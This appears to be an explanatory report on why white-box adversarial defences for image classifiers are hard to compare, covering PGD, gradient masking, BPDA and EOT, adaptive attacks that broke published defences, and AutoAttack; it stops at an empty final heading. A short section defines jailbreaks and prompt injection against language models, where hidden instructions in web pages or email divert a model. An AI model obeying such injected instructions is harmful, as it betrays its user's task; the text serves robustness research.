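# Why white-box adversarial defences are hard to compare fairly

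## What a white-box robustness figure measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier that recognised the original misclassifies the altered copy. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences, including special training, filters that clean an image before classification, and detectors that reject suspicious inputs. Other researchers broke most of these defences soon after publication, using stronger attacks than those in the original papers.

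A white-box defence is one claimed to hold against an attacker who knows the model and the defence completely. The usual evidence is a single number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs the classifier still gets right under attack. Ranking defences by robust accuracy is often a mistake because of how researchers obtain the number.

### Threat models and access

A threat model states what the attacker knows, what it may change, what resources it may use, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. Success may mean any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The owner of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. For images, the most common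 limit on changes is the maximum norm, which caps the change to any single pixel value at ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often set ε to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The cap makes the claim precise enough to test, although Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to respect it.

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, and can compute gradients through all of them. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may or may not include the model's confidence scores. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that designers should assume their opponent knows how the system works. The defender can still keep small secrets, such as a cryptographic key, provided that they are easy to replace and the attacker cannot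 extract them. For example, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give their attacker the distribution of a defence's random choices but not the choices themselves. A defence that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker under the same limits, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

"White-box defence" has two meanings in the literature. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses "white-box" to describe what the attacker knows. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language-model security with its own experiments, lists four "white-box-only defenses", using the word to describe what the defender needs. One of the four, GradSafe, inspects the model's gradients to spot malicious prompts, so nobody can run it on a model that is reachable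 only through a public interface. A defence can be white-box in either sense without the other. A filter that compresses an image before classification needs no access to the model's internals, yet its designers may claim that it resists a fully informed attacker, while a defence that reads those internals may never have been tested against such an attacker. This report uses the first sense unless it says otherwise.

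### Worst-case robust accuracy

Take a classifier f and a test image x with true label y, and let S(x) be the set of all altered copies of x that the threat model allows. Worst-case robust accuracy is then

R(f) = E [ min over x′ in S(x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

The term 1{f(x′) = y} equals 1 when the classifier labels the copy x′ correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The minimum over S(x) is 1 if the classifier labels every allowed copy correctly and 0 otherwise. E is the average over test inputs. A value of 45% means that for 45 in every 100 test images, no allowed change causes an error.

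*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the same idea from the attacker's side, as the largest loss the attacker can cause, where loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The defender then tries to choose weights that make this maximum small. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the paper's quantity is one minus the R(f) above.

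Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate by running the classifier on a sample of images and counting the correct answers. Worst-case accuracy requires a search through S(x) for every image in the sample. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. With ε at 8, each value can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so there are up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed copies, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

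### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can check every altered copy of an image, so attackers follow the slope of the loss. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, while projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

1. Start at a random point in S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker in which direction a change to each pixel value raises the loss.
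3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into S(x): if a value has moved more than ε from the original, reset it to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the classifier gets the final image wrong.

Each round replaces x′ with Proj( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) ), where ∇L is the gradient and Proj is the resetting in step 4. An attacker with extra time restarts from other random points and keeps any x′ that succeeds.

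A network's robustness figure depends on the attack settings. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. When they attacked that same network, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step gradient attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps.

### The attack gap

When an attack succeeds on an image, it proves that the image is not robust, because it has found an allowed copy that the classifier gets wrong. If the attack fails, such a copy may still exist, since the search could have missed it. The images that survive an attack are therefore the truly robust ones plus any the attack missed, so the measured robustness figure is equal to or higher than the true one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states that exact verification is intractable in general,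 so researchers report an upper bound, which stronger attacks tighten.

Write M(f, a) for the robust accuracy of classifier f measured with attack a. The attack gap is

G(f, a) = M(f, a) − R(f), which is never negative.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, introduced this quantity as a model's "obscurity" to an adversary. Finding a better attack gives a lower bound on it. In the example just given, the true accuracy is at most 45.8%, so the one-step attack had a gap of at least 10.3 points. Those figures don't show how large the gap was after twenty steps. Without a proof about the network, the exact gap is known only when an attack drives accuracy to zero, because the true accuracy must then also be zero.

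Part of the gap comes from the loss. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that PGD maximises a substitute for the attacker's real goal. The substitute is usually cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct label. In a made-up example, one altered image leaves the correct label at 40% and two wrong labels at 30% each, while another leaves the correct label at 45% and one wrong label at 55%. Cross-entropy is higher for the first image, so an attack that maximised it perfectly would choose that image, which the model still classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies. Xia and colleagues found failed attacks of this kind on a CIFAR-10 network, where the loss rose a lot but the model's confidence was spread over many classes. The rest of the gap comes from the search,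 which can stop on a local peak or follow a useless gradient. Xia and colleagues also count a third error, the mismatch between the formal set S(x) and everything a person would consider the same picture. This error belongs to the threat model, so improving the attack cannot remove it.

Researchers can at least detect very weak attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defence so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then running the original attack on the altered version. If the attack finds none, its failure on the real defence is no evidence of robustness. However, passing this test does not show that the measured robustness is close to the true robustness.

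### Comparing two defences

Suppose one paper measures defence f with attack a and another measures defence g with attack b. Each measured figure is the true figure plus a gap, so subtracting one from the other gives

M(f, a) − M(g, b) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [G(f, a) − G(g, b)]

The measured difference in robustness between two defences equals the true difference plus the difference in their attack gaps. Readers want the true difference, but papers report the sum. Although both gaps are non-negative, their difference can have either sign. If the weaker defence's gap is larger by more than the stronger defence's true lead, the measured ranking is reversed.

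Running the same attack on both defences does not ensure that a and b are equal, because the gap depends on the defence as well as the attack. It does remove one source of unfairness, and Carlini and colleagues are right that it is useless to learn that one defence wins against attack X and another against attack Y. But there is, as they put it, "no universally strongest attack", because each attack relies on assumptions about the model that some models violate. PGD, for instance, relies on informative gradients, and a defence can make gradients uninformative without removing any adversarial examples (the literature calls this gradient masking).

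Uesato and colleagues report a case where every term of the identity is known. They made adversarial images against an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and gave the same images to a version that first applied JPEG compression. Accuracy was 0% for the undefended classifier and 15% for the JPEG version. They then attacked the JPEG version directly with SPSA, which estimates gradients by comparing the model's outputs on randomly shifted inputs, without computing them through the model. The JPEG version's accuracy fell to 0%. The true difference between the two classifiers was therefore zero, and the 15-point advantage came entirely from a difference in gaps.

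How much SPSA overstates robustness also depends on the defence. It left no gap between measured and true robustness on the JPEG defence. But on a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples newly generated at each step), it left accuracy at 51% where PGD had reduced it to 47%, so it overstated robustness by at least four points.

The gap between measured and true robustness can vary even among networks without unusual defences. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that accuracy is commonly overestimated even in conventionally trained networks, partly because of numerical instability when gradients are computed near zero. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) compared accuracy under ten-step PGD with accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger fixed set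 of attacks, and found that low-quality training data can inflate the PGD figure. Two networks with the same design and training method can therefore have different gaps under the same attack because their training images differ.

An example with invented numbers shows how a ranking can reverse. A laboratory tests two classifiers on 1,000 images. The first was adversarially trained, and the second has an input filter that makes gradients unreliable. The laboratory does not know the true robustness figures.

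| Classifier | Attack | True robust accuracy | Attack gap | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | PGD | 45% | 3 points | 48% |
| Filter | PGD | 30% | 30 points | 60% |
| Filter | Attack built for the filter | 30% | 5 points | 35% |

Under PGD, the filter appears 12 points more robust than the other classifier. It is actually 15 points less robust, but PGD overestimates its robustness by 27 points more than the other classifier's (−15 + 27 = 12). With an attack built for the filter, the measured deficit is 13 points, which is close to the true one, even though the two classifiers have now faced different attacks. A correct comparison requires the overestimates to be about equal, or at least to differ by less than the defences' true robustness does. Using the same attack on both is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

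Published results contain reversals of this kind. Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and ordinary gradients no longer pass through it. Combined with adversarial training, it originally scored 80% on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed for the encoded inputs. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then attacked the same model using a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%. The encoding had appeared to add 33 points, but under the new attack it lowered accuracy by 17. The 30% and 47% figures are also upper bounds, so even the corrected ranking is provisional. The evidence for it is that many people had attacked plain adversarial training with PGD and related methods without getting accuracy much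 below 47%.

### The same problem in language models

For language models, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets the model to produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task.

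A weak attack now makes the figure too low, whereas before it made it too high. If the gap is the worst-case success rate minus the measured one, the identity still holds with a change of sign, so the measured difference equals the true difference minus the difference in gaps. Scoring the attacks adds another source of error. Checking whether a classifier has mislabelled a test photograph only requires comparing two labels, but a judge, which may be a model or a fixed rule, has to decide whether a paragraph of text counts as a successful attack. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can push the measured rate above the true one, and then the figure is no longer a bound in either direction. Hong and colleagues found that measured success rates changed when they rescored identical outputs and changed only the description of the forbidden behaviour that the judge received.

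## The case for a separate attack on each defence

One response to unequal attack gaps is to study how each defence works and build a new attack for it, called an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define this as an attack constructed after a defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. They argue that every new defence needs one. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that each adaptive attack must be tuned to its target. Nicholas Carlini is an author of both papers.

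Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explains the reasoning with a weak cipher, ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Anyone can read the message by shifting back 13 places. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails every time, but the cipher is no safer, because an attacker who knows about the change will shift back 14. The designer could go on to try every other shift, and then other letter substitutions, defeating each earlier attack without making the messages any more secure. Carlini thinks the same is true of image classifiers, because there are often thousands of ways to make a fixed attack fail, however powerful it is, by breaking some detail it relies on.

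Designers can tune a defence to one attack without meaning to. Someone who runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on each draft of a defence and keeps the highest-scoring draft will tend to keep whatever interferes with PGD, whether or not it removes any adversarial examples. Once attacks like PGD became the standard benchmark, new defences appeared that seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues noticed this and looked for a common cause.

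### Gradient masking

Under gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads PGD to them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A pixel at 110 becomes 96, and so does the same pixel at 109 or 111. Tiny changes don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. Yet an attacker who may move each value by 8 could raise this pixel to 113, which rounds to 128, so a change of 3 in the input becomes a change of 32 after rounding.

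Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes masking unavoidable, and they identify three causes. Rounding produces shattered gradients, which don't exist or are incorrect. Defences that make random choices on each run produce stochastic gradients, and a gradient computed for one set of choices can mislead the attacker about the next. Defences that pass the image through a very long chain of computations produce vanishing or exploding gradients, because the slopes of all the steps multiply together and the product becomes too small or too large to use.

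Masking often leaves symptoms. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means the white-box attack is defective. For example, the designers of thermometer encoding, a defence that turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros, reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but a black-box attack using adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. Another symptom is an attack that still fails when it may change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, since it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

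### Two tools for recovering a gradient

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the step that blocks the gradient and f is the ordinary network behind it. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole is the slope of f times the slope of g. If g is rounding, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero however steep f may be. But g(x) has to stay close to x, or the network would no longer recognise the picture. The attacker can therefore treat g as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1:

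∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In the rounding example, the attacker rounds 110 to 96, computes the network's gradient at 96, and uses that gradient to adjust the original pixel value of 110. If the gradient points upwards, a few small steps take the pixel past 112 and the rounded value jumps.

When g changes its input too much for this shortcut, the attacker finds a smooth function that resembles g and uses that function's gradient instead. The attacker uses this substitute only on the backward pass, where gradients are computed, and still runs the image through the real defence on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

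Randomised defences call for a different tool, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Let t be a random transformation that the defence draws from a distribution T, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The attacker wants an image that fools the classifier on average over these draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so

∇ E over t∼T [ f(t(x)) ] = E over t∼T [ ∇f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)), summing over k random draws tᵢ

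At each step, the attacker runs the defence k times and follows the mean gradient. Athalye and colleagues used this averaging against defences such as stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step, and fixing divisions by numbers close to zero, reduced its accuracy to 0% at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8.

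BPDA and EOT are general methods that must be adapted to each defence, so they do not amount to a single attack for all defences. The attacker must work out which step blocks the gradient, choose a substitute that resembles that step, and find out what the defence randomises.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, always within the threat model that the designers had chosen. The figures for four of them before and after the new attacks are as follows.

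| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean photographs | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
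| PixelDefend, which shifts an image towards what a generative model considers probable | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that took many more of the random choices into account, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EOT) approximates such an attack by sampling the random choices. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the defence's accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

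The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. Attacks succeeded on many images, but on no more than the designers had reported. Adversarial training changes only a network's weights, so gradients pass through it as usual and PGD is already a well-matched attack.

### Thirteen defences whose designers knew better

After 2018 designers had little excuse for not knowing about adaptive attacks, and by 2020 these had become the expected way to test a defence. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences published at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The designers had reported an explicit adaptive evaluation for all but three. The team still circumvented all thirteen, using white-box access and staying within the original limits on changes to the input.

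"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" breaks thirteen defences, which were chosen for "illustrative and pedagogical purposes" and are deliberately varied. Five try to detect adversarial inputs, one protects a speech-to-text system, and one is meant for attacks that alter only a few pixels. Few rely mainly on adversarial training. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review recorded some concern about how systematic this choice was. The success rate of thirteen out of thirteen is therefore a poor estimate of how many published defences would fail. The result does establish that a designer's statement that a defence survived an adaptive attack is weak evidence, because ten sets of designers had made such a statement and were wrong.

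Tramèr and colleagues draw general advice for attackers from mistakes that recur across the thirteen defences. They recommend starting with the simplest attack that might work and adding complications only when it fails. The attack should cover the whole defence, or something close to it, because designers often leave a component out of the version they attack. It should also target the component most responsible for the apparent robustness. If the natural goal is hard to optimise, an easier one may do, such as steering the image towards one chosen class. The loss has to be consistent, meaning that improving it brings the attacker closer to success. If the search stalls, the attacker should change the search method before concluding that the defence works. Defences that include adversarial training need a strong attack during training as well as afterwards.

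Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with techniques that were already in the literature. The difficulty was working out which techniques to use against each defence.

### Two defences that need different attacks

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) and The Odds are Odd are both among the thirteen, and they resist ordinary attacks for unrelated reasons.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) introduced k-WTA, which keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and two units produce 5.00 and 4.99, only the 5.00 is kept. A tiny change to the image can reverse their order, and then the first unit drops to zero and the second jumps from zero to about 5. The network's output is full of such jumps, so a gradient computed at one point describes only a very small region around it. Xiao and colleagues write that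 k-WTA "purposely invalidates" the gradient, and report that their networks beat conventional ones under white-box attacks in every case they tested. Those attacks included PGD and two other gradient methods, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of several recent defences.

To break k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues needed a gradient that held over a wider area. *Beware the Black-Box* reports that they increased the number of PGD steps to 400 and used averaging to estimate the gradient better. This resembles EOT, except that k-WTA contains no randomness, so the attacker has to add it. Averaging over many nearby points largely cancels the jumps and leaves the gradient's general direction.

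The Odds are Odd, published in 2019 by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, leaves the network unchanged and adds a detector. The detector examines the scores the network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. It adds random noise to the image and measures how these scores change. An ordinary photograph's scores stay roughly the same, while a typical adversarial image's scores shift in a characteristic way, and the detector rejects images whose scores shift too much. The network's gradients are still usable, so PGD easily produces a misclassified image, but the detector can recognise it from the shift in its scores.

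Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed the goal of the attack and left the gradient as it was. They took an unaltered image u from another class and searched for an allowed copy x′ of the original whose scores matched those of u. If z(x) stands for the list of scores, the attacker minimises

‖ z(x′) − z(u) ‖² over x′ in S(x)

An image with a close match gets the wrong label, and its scores look like those of an innocent photograph.

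| | k-Winners-Take-All | The Odds are Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Why PGD falls short | The gradient is valid only over a tiny region | The misclassified image has unusual scores |
| What the new attack changes | How the attacker estimates the gradient | What the attacker optimises |
| Measure | Robust accuracy | Share of adversarial images detected |
| Before | 13.1% with ordinary training, 50.0% with adversarial training | 71.4% |
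| After | 0% with ordinary training, 0.16% with adversarial training | 0% |

Swapping the two attacks would make both defences look strong without measuring either, because each attack was designed for a different problem. The averaging attack would produce misclassified images of the kind the detector was built to catch, since nothing in that attack makes the scores look normal. Score matching with ordinary gradients would run into the same jumps on k-WTA that stopped PGD, because the new loss passes through the same layers.

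The 50.0% figure for k-WTA with adversarial training needs closer examination because adversarial training alone had held at around 47% against years of attacks. Adding k-WTA seems to have removed the protection that the training normally gives. Athalye and colleagues attributed a similar loss under thermometer encoding to weak attacks during training. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the examples that an attack finds, so if masked gradients weaken the attack, the network learns to resist only weak examples. The same thing probably happened with k-WTA.

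### Mismatched comparisons

Carlini says it would be unfair to call a new defence 80 percentage points more effective than an older one because the new defence scores 90% against fixed attacks and the older one scores 10% against adaptive attacks. In 2018 he considered this the most common kind of comparison in the literature. He likens it to claiming that a simple network is better than an advanced one because the simple network gets 99% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the advanced one gets 95% on the much harder CIFAR-10.

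If we read both scores as robust accuracy, each is an upper bound, so A's true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 90% and B's anywhere from 0% to 10%. The true difference could be anything from 90 points in A's favour to 10 points in B's, so we can't tell from the reported 80-point lead which defence is better.

This kind of comparison also penalises defences that have been studied more. Attackers concentrate on published defences, so an older defence's figure falls as better attacks appear, while a new defence's first figure reflects only the attacks its designers tried. Testing both defences with the same fixed attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Xiao and colleagues compared k-WTA with conventional networks this way, and k-WTA scored higher every time. Carlini argues that a high score under existing attacks is no longer an achievement. He counted more than 200 papers proposing defences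 by 2018, and thought that well over half already stopped attackers restricted to existing methods.

### Skill and repeatability

The main objection to designing a separate adaptive attack for each defence is that the result depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the defence. Two capable teams may report different figures for the same defence, and a laboratory cannot turn careful thought about how a defence works into a standard test. Reviewers of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues raised versions of this objection. One worried that future designers would neglect strong adaptive attacks, deliberately or not, and asked whether the observed failures could be condensed into a few automated strategies. Another noted that PGD with better settings had broken many of the defences, and asked how many of the thirteen needed a careful attack of their own when an automated method such as AutoAttack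 was available.

Results from Athalye and colleagues give the objection some force. Defense-GAN, the defence they defeated only partially, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial images that the model could produce itself, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged and had an accuracy of 0%. The attack failed against the real version because it finds the nearest image only approximately. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%. This result does not show whether the remaining accuracy reflects the strength of the defence or the limits of the attackers' skill. That skill stops mattering only when an adaptive attack reduces accuracy to zero. Otherwise, as with a fixed attack, a better attack might lower accuracy further by an unknown amount. The method is therefore much better at identifying worthless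 defences than at ranking those that partly work.

Tramèr and colleagues see the use of familiar techniques as a strength of their results. If the attacks had needed new techniques, designers could have said that the right tools did not exist yet. But the tools existed, and most of the designers had tried to use them and still overestimated their defences, so the fault was in how people carried out evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Other researchers can use the released code to rerun each attack on the defence it was designed for, but not to repeat the process of designing the attack.

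Three of the same researchers, Tramèr, Carlini and Brendel, later worked with Roland Zimmermann on a check that others can repeat. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes the test with planted adversarial examples, which works like this:

1. Take a test image and sample some points close to it, and others at the very edge of the permitted changes.
2. Keep all the layers of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the close points from the edge points.
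3. If it separates them perfectly, every edge point is now an adversarial example for the original image. If it doesn't, skip the image.
4. Run the designers' own attack on the modified network and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The four researchers applied this test to thirteen defences, only two of which, k-WTA and The Odds are Odd, were also in the 2020 set. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. In one, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, which led the researchers to a bug that kept changing some of the network's internal statistics while the attack ran. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

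This partly answers the objection, because a reader can now reject a weak evaluation without having the skill to break the defence. However, two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the network had predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not catch this because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. Four improved attacks also failed the test even though they had broken their defences, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. The procedure also assumes a network with a standard final layer, so designers of defences without one have to build their own version of the test.

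## The case for one common test on a restricted class of defences

Designers who test their own defences must choose step sizes, loss functions and numbers of restarts, and poor choices make a defence look better than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could make poor choices. It attributed this to the lack of a procedure that works on a new defence without adjustment, and introduced AutoAttack to provide one. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the result does not depend on the skill of whoever runs it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, which ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and admits only the kinds of defence that AutoAttack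 can handle.

A shared attack can rank defences wrongly because its attack gap differs between defences. Restricting the test to defences on which the attack is strong keeps all the gaps small. The difference between two defences' gaps is never more than the larger gap, so the ranking of any two defences is correct if their scores differ by more than the larger of their two gaps.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

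Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running the attack for longer achieves little. Their version, Auto-PGD, changes the step size as it goes:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which can carry a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other.
2. Check progress at set points, which become more frequent towards the end. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.
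3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size stayed the same there.
4. After halving, return to the best image so far and continue from it.

The search therefore covers a wide area first and then concentrates on the most promising part. The only setting left to choose is the total number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks, with the cross-entropy loss for every attack. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

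### A loss that ignores scale

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its choices but can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy. Suppose the scores are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two others. The classifier converts these into a probability of about 87% for the correct class. If the scores are 500, 300 and 100, that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. A network with large scores can therefore have masked gradients without any special defence.

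Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), where "logits" is the technical name for the scores:

DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The denominator is also a difference between scores, so any common factor cancels. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if every score is multiplied by 100. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong.

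One CIFAR-10 network classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that only to 79.67%. With a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong classes, accuracy fell to 41.16%. Croce and Hein found that just dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective, which confirms that scale was the main problem.

### Why there are four attacks

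AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Two are forms of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the DLR loss to target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD searches for the largest loss within a limit on the size of the change. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the classifier's scores, so it can still work when the gradients are useless.

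Three of the four attacks fail badly on some network where another succeeds. On k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), the defence whose output has many small jumps, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. On another CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. The DLR version was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks on any deterministic network in the study, while the worst shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy version.

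### Forty-nine networks re-tested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the designers' figure, which they had obtained with 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

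Some of these corrections changed the ranking, as four CIFAR-10 networks show.

| Defence | Designers' figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation, a variant that also alters the training labels | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 52.4% | 18.50% |

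In the results reported by their designers, adversarial interpolation ranked first of the four defences and standard adversarial training ranked last. Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training ranked second and adversarial interpolation third.

These results show that AutoAttack was stronger than the designers' attacks, but not how close it came to the true worst case. That gap can be bounded for one network, which its designers trained on handwritten digits in a way that allows a mathematical proof of robustness. The proof guarantees a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimated the worst-case accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points.

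On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy that can be proved is much lower than the accuracy measured under attack, so the evidence that attacks come close to the true robust accuracy is indirect. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the three best attacks on Mądry's adversarially trained network gave accuracies within 0.07 percentage points of each other. This suggests that the measured accuracy is close to the true one, although the attacks could all be missing the same adversarial examples.

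### The leaderboard's admission rules

RobustBench has three rules about how a classifier may work. The first is that its gradients must generally be non-zero. This rule excludes thermometer encoding and other defences that round pixel values. Attackers can get past the rounding with BPDA, but they have to adapt it to each defence, which makes the procedure hard to standardise. Black-box attacks don't need to be adapted in this way, but they usually perform worse than attacks with good gradients.

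The second rule is that the classifier must always give the same answer to the same image. Averaging over a defence's random choices (the EOT method) is sometimes not enough to attack it well. Random choices also make robust accuracy ambiguous, since the same image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to such defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and got lower accuracy than the designers had reported on all nine randomised entries they tried. But a stronger attack could still lower the accuracy much further.

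The third rule forbids defences that run an optimisation while classifying an image. An attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of that optimisation, which is difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and attacks on such defences usually need hand-designed losses.

Designers must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves, allowing changes of up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

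The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. AutoAttack warns of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The organisers then try an adaptive attack and invite others to do so.

### What the leaderboard shows

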